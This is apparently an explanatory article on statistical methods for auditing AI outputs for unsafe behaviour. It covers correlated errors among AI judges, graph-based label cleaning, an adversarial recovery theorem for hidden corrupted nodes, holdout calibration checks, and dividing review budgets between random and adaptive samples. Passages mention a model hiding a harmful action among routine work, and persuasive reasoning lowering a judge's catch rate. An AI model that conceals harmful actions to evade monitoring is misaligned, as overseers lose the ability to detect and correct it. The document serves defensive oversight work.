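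Some methods for cleaning labels can't detect when a reviewer has wrongly passed a whole group of similar outputs. *Learning on Graphs under Label Noise* (2023) flags nodes whose predicted labels differ greatly from their neighbours'. In a wrongly passed group, all the neighbours agree, so no node stands out.

Adding more AI judges also helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten judges which of two responses was better and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. By the design-effect formula, the ten judges were worth

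10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

independent ones. Three stronger judges from different companies were right more than 90% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a dataset about safety, these three judges had an average accuracy of 71%, while their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence would predict fewer than one.

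A second judge of a different kind may repeat the first judge's mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with classifiers that return only probabilities, on tasks such as grading essays and chatbot replies. On one classifier's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Sending a classifier's uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

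An auditor might also put labels from earlier reviews into an AI judge's prompt as examples. Most of those labels will be "safe", which could make the judge too lenient. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found this kind of effect in judges that grade answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted so many answers that measured accuracy on one benchmark rose by 26.8 points. An equal skew towards rejection had no such effect. The paper recommends balancing the examples and averaging results over at least four different selections of them.

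A careful panel can reread a random sample of outputs, without seeing the earlier verdicts, to detect shared errors. For each mistake it finds, the panel should reread several neighbours. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set of labels to measure each judge's accuracy and find mistakes that the judges share. Giving neighbouring outputs to different reviewers also helps, since one person's blind spot is then less likely to affect a whole group of similar outputs.

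The auditor can also correct for a judge's known error rates. If the judge flags a share a of the outputs, catches a share t of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones, the misbehaviour rate is

p = (a − f) / (t − f).

If a judge flags 3% of outputs, catches 80% of unsafe ones and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, then about 2.5% of outputs are unsafe. But in a part of the corpus where persuasive reasoning has reduced the judge's catch rate to 10%, the same share of flags implies that about 22% are unsafe. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both error rates in its estimate, and one version lets them differ between regions. The auditor still needs trusted labels from each region to know how much they differ.

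### Unsafe outputs that someone hides on purpose

In all these cases the graph is wrong by accident. Bressan and colleagues study networks in which an adversary deliberately hides bad nodes, such as fake accounts on a social network or web pages created to promote one another. Their results apply to AI outputs only by analogy.

Their model starts with any graph of n honest nodes. The adversary then does two things:

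1. It adds up to n corrupted nodes, with any edges it likes among them.
2. It links the corrupted nodes to at most b honest nodes, using as many edges as it likes.

The adversary's budget, b, counts honest nodes rather than edges, so a thousand fake accounts that all follow the same celebrity use up only 1. This is because fake accounts are easy to create, but getting genuine users to connect with them takes effort.

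The auditor sees the finished graph and can query any node to learn whether it is corrupted, but doesn't know b or the number of corrupted nodes. The goal is weak recovery, which means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the auditor must return a set that misclassifies at most a share γ of all nodes. Errors include both corrupted nodes left out of the set and uncorrupted nodes included in it.

The theorem depends on frontiers. The frontier of a set is the number of nodes outside it that have at least one neighbour inside it. Let F be the smallest frontier, in the honest graph, of any set that contains a substantial share of the honest nodes and leaves out a substantial share. Bressan and colleagues prove that a practical algorithm achieves weak recovery if the number of queries is at least of the order of

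(1/γ) × (log(1/δ) + b √(log n)),

multiplied by a power of log(1/γ), and if b is at most of the order of

γ⁶ F / (log³(1/γ) √(log n)).

If the corrupted nodes are a constant share of the graph and the auditor accepts a number of errors equal to a fraction ε of the corrupted nodes, about b/ε queries are enough, ignoring constants and logarithms. With b = 50 and ε = 10%, that is about 500 queries.

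The algorithm first queries random nodes to check that corruption isn't negligible. It then looks for a large set with a small frontier and queries random nodes inside and outside the set to find out which side is corrupted. It removes the corrupted side and repeats the search on the rest.

This works only if the honest part of the graph has high vertex expansion. The expansion of a set is the size of its frontier divided by the product of the numbers of nodes inside and outside it. If every large honest set has many outside neighbours, a large set with few of them must be mostly corrupted. If expansion is low, an ordinary cluster can look like a hidden corrupted group. In the corpus of 1,000 unconnected templates, F is zero and the guarantee is useless, even though the same structure made other methods very efficient. F is also zero in a graph with no edges, where the number of queries must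 grow in proportion to the number of nodes.

The guarantee also fails when unsafe outputs resemble many ordinary ones. Suppose 20,000 of 100,000 outputs are unsafe, and each has edges to ten random safe outputs. About 92% of the safe outputs then have an unsafe neighbour, so b is about 73,000. For ε = 10%, b/ε is 730,000, more than seven times the size of the corpus. This b is also over its limit, because it must be far smaller than F, which can't exceed the 80,000 safe outputs.

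The analogy with fake accounts is weakest here. A fake account needs a real user to accept its request, but the auditor's software draws an edge between an unsafe output and a safe one whenever they look similar, without anyone's approval. A model that hides one harmful action in pages of routine work could therefore make b large with almost no effort.

The theorem is also hard to apply when misbehaviour is rare. If 1% of outputs are unsafe, labelling everything safe gives an error of only 1%, so a useful γ must be smaller than that. Even at γ = 1%, γ⁶ is one in a trillion. In a corpus of 100,000, the condition then allows no links between safe and unsafe outputs unless the unstated constant is enormous. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing which graphs are vulnerable than for planning how many outputs to review.

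An auditor worried about concealment can favour edges based on information that a model can't easily influence, such as the environment or checkpoint in the developer's records. Random reviews offer stronger protection, because resembling safe outputs doesn't lower an output's chance of selection.

### Three checks with a random holdout

The auditor can test whether neighbours tend to share labels by reviewing a random sample of outputs and one random neighbour of each, then counting the pairs in which both outputs are unsafe. Shuffling the neighbours' labels many times shows how often chance alone would produce at least that many. If 300 pairs contain three unsafe outputs in the original sample and three among the neighbours, shuffled labels would produce at least one pair with both outputs unsafe about 3% of the time, and two or more about 0.02% of the time. Even one such pair is some evidence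 that the graph is informative.

This test uses 600 reviews and can miss a useful graph. If half of an unsafe output's neighbours are unsafe, three unsafe outputs would produce no match an eighth of the time. The auditor can also shuffle labels only within each environment, to check whether text similarity adds any information beyond the environment. Peel and colleagues have a related test for networks whose labels are all known. It compares the number of bits needed to describe the network when nodes are grouped by their real labels with the number needed when they are grouped by shuffled ones.

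The auditor can also use the holdout to check whether the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 1% of outputs with a predicted probability of 1% are unsafe. The auditor saves the predictions before the holdout's labels arrive, then compares their sum with the number of outputs reviewers find unsafe. If the predictions for 300 outputs add up to 3 and reviewers find 9 unsafe, the model's probabilities are probably too low, since a count that high would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time if they were calibrated.

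The auditor should check the low probabilities separately. Suppose 250 of the holdout outputs had predictions of 0.1% or less. If those predictions were accurate, the expected number of unsafe outputs among them would be at most 0.25, and two or more would occur less than 3% of the time. This check could reveal confident mistakes like those in the Weddell Sea food web.

The remaining check is an elusion test, in which the auditor reviews a random sample of the outputs that the model classifies as safe. If a sample of 300 contains one unsafe output, the 95% upper bound on the unsafe rate among all outputs classified as safe is about 1.6%, compared with 1% if the sample contains none. The auditor should also find out why the model missed that output. For example, if its nearest neighbours are safe but other outputs from its environment are unsafe, the graph probably needs stronger links between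 outputs from the same environment.

These checks depend on accurate labels in the holdout. Lewis and colleagues distinguish between stopping rules that assume every reviewer's decision is correct and rules that assume this only for the random sample. An audit with a limited budget can likewise have its most careful reviewers label the holdout. If the auditor changes the graph in response to the holdout results, they must test the new version on a new random sample.

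### Dividing the budget between random and adaptive reviews

Tax authorities face a similar choice between finding individual cases of unpaid tax and estimating the total. The US Internal Revenue Service carries out about 15,000 random audits a year to estimate unpaid tax, and separate targeted audits to collect it. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used past random audits to simulate methods of combining the two. Each method could select 600 returns a year from more than 10,000.

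| Plan | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All audits random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted amounts only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| 10% random, estimate from a model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| 10% random, estimate from those audits only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |

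Adaptive bin sampling sorts tax returns into groups by predicted unpaid tax, chooses high-risk groups more often, and selects returns at random within the chosen group. Because the selection probabilities are known, the audit results can be used to estimate total unpaid tax without bias. Its audits found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random audits, but its estimate varied 1.7 times as much.

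The model-based estimate with 10% random audits had the smallest total error, about 10% with bias and variation combined. But Henderson and colleagues could measure its bias only because they already knew the true amount. An auditor of AI outputs wouldn't know that amount, so they couldn't tell whether the bias was 6% or 60%.

Reserving a fixed 10% of the budget for random reviews is also risky when misbehaviour is rare. In the IRS data, nearly half of random audits found at least $200 of unpaid tax, so even a small random sample contained many cases. With a budget of 300 AI outputs, 10% is only 30 random reviews, and if all 30 were safe, the upper bound on the misbehaviour rate would still be about 10%. It is better to base the number of random reviews on the claim the audit has to support. The table shows some options for a budget of 1,000 reviews and a large corpus.

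| Random reviews | Adaptive reviews | 95% upper bound if all random reviews are safe | Chance that the random reviews include a fault affecting 0.5% of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 3.0% | 39% |
| 300 | 700 | 1.0% | 78% |
| 500 | 500 | 0.6% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% | 99% |

If the audit has to show that the rate is below about 1%, it needs at least 300 random reviews, and the other 700 can go to adaptive search. Measuring what share of all unsafe outputs the search found takes many more random reviews. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* gives a typical requirement of about 385 relevant documents in the random sample. If 1% of outputs were unsafe, an auditor would need about 38,500 random reviews to find that many.

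The same paper mentions that the auditor can end the adaptive search and then review only random outputs. The auditor can decide when to switch by comparing the search's results with the predictions saved before each review. If the model predicted 30 unsafe outputs among the first 300 adaptive reviews and reviewers found only four, the graph is probably a poor guide, and the remaining 400 reviews would be more useful on random outputs. As long as the decision to switch doesn't depend on the labels in the initial random sample, the auditor can add these 400 reviews to the 300 in that sample. If all 700 outputs were safe, the bound would fall from 1% to about 0.4%.
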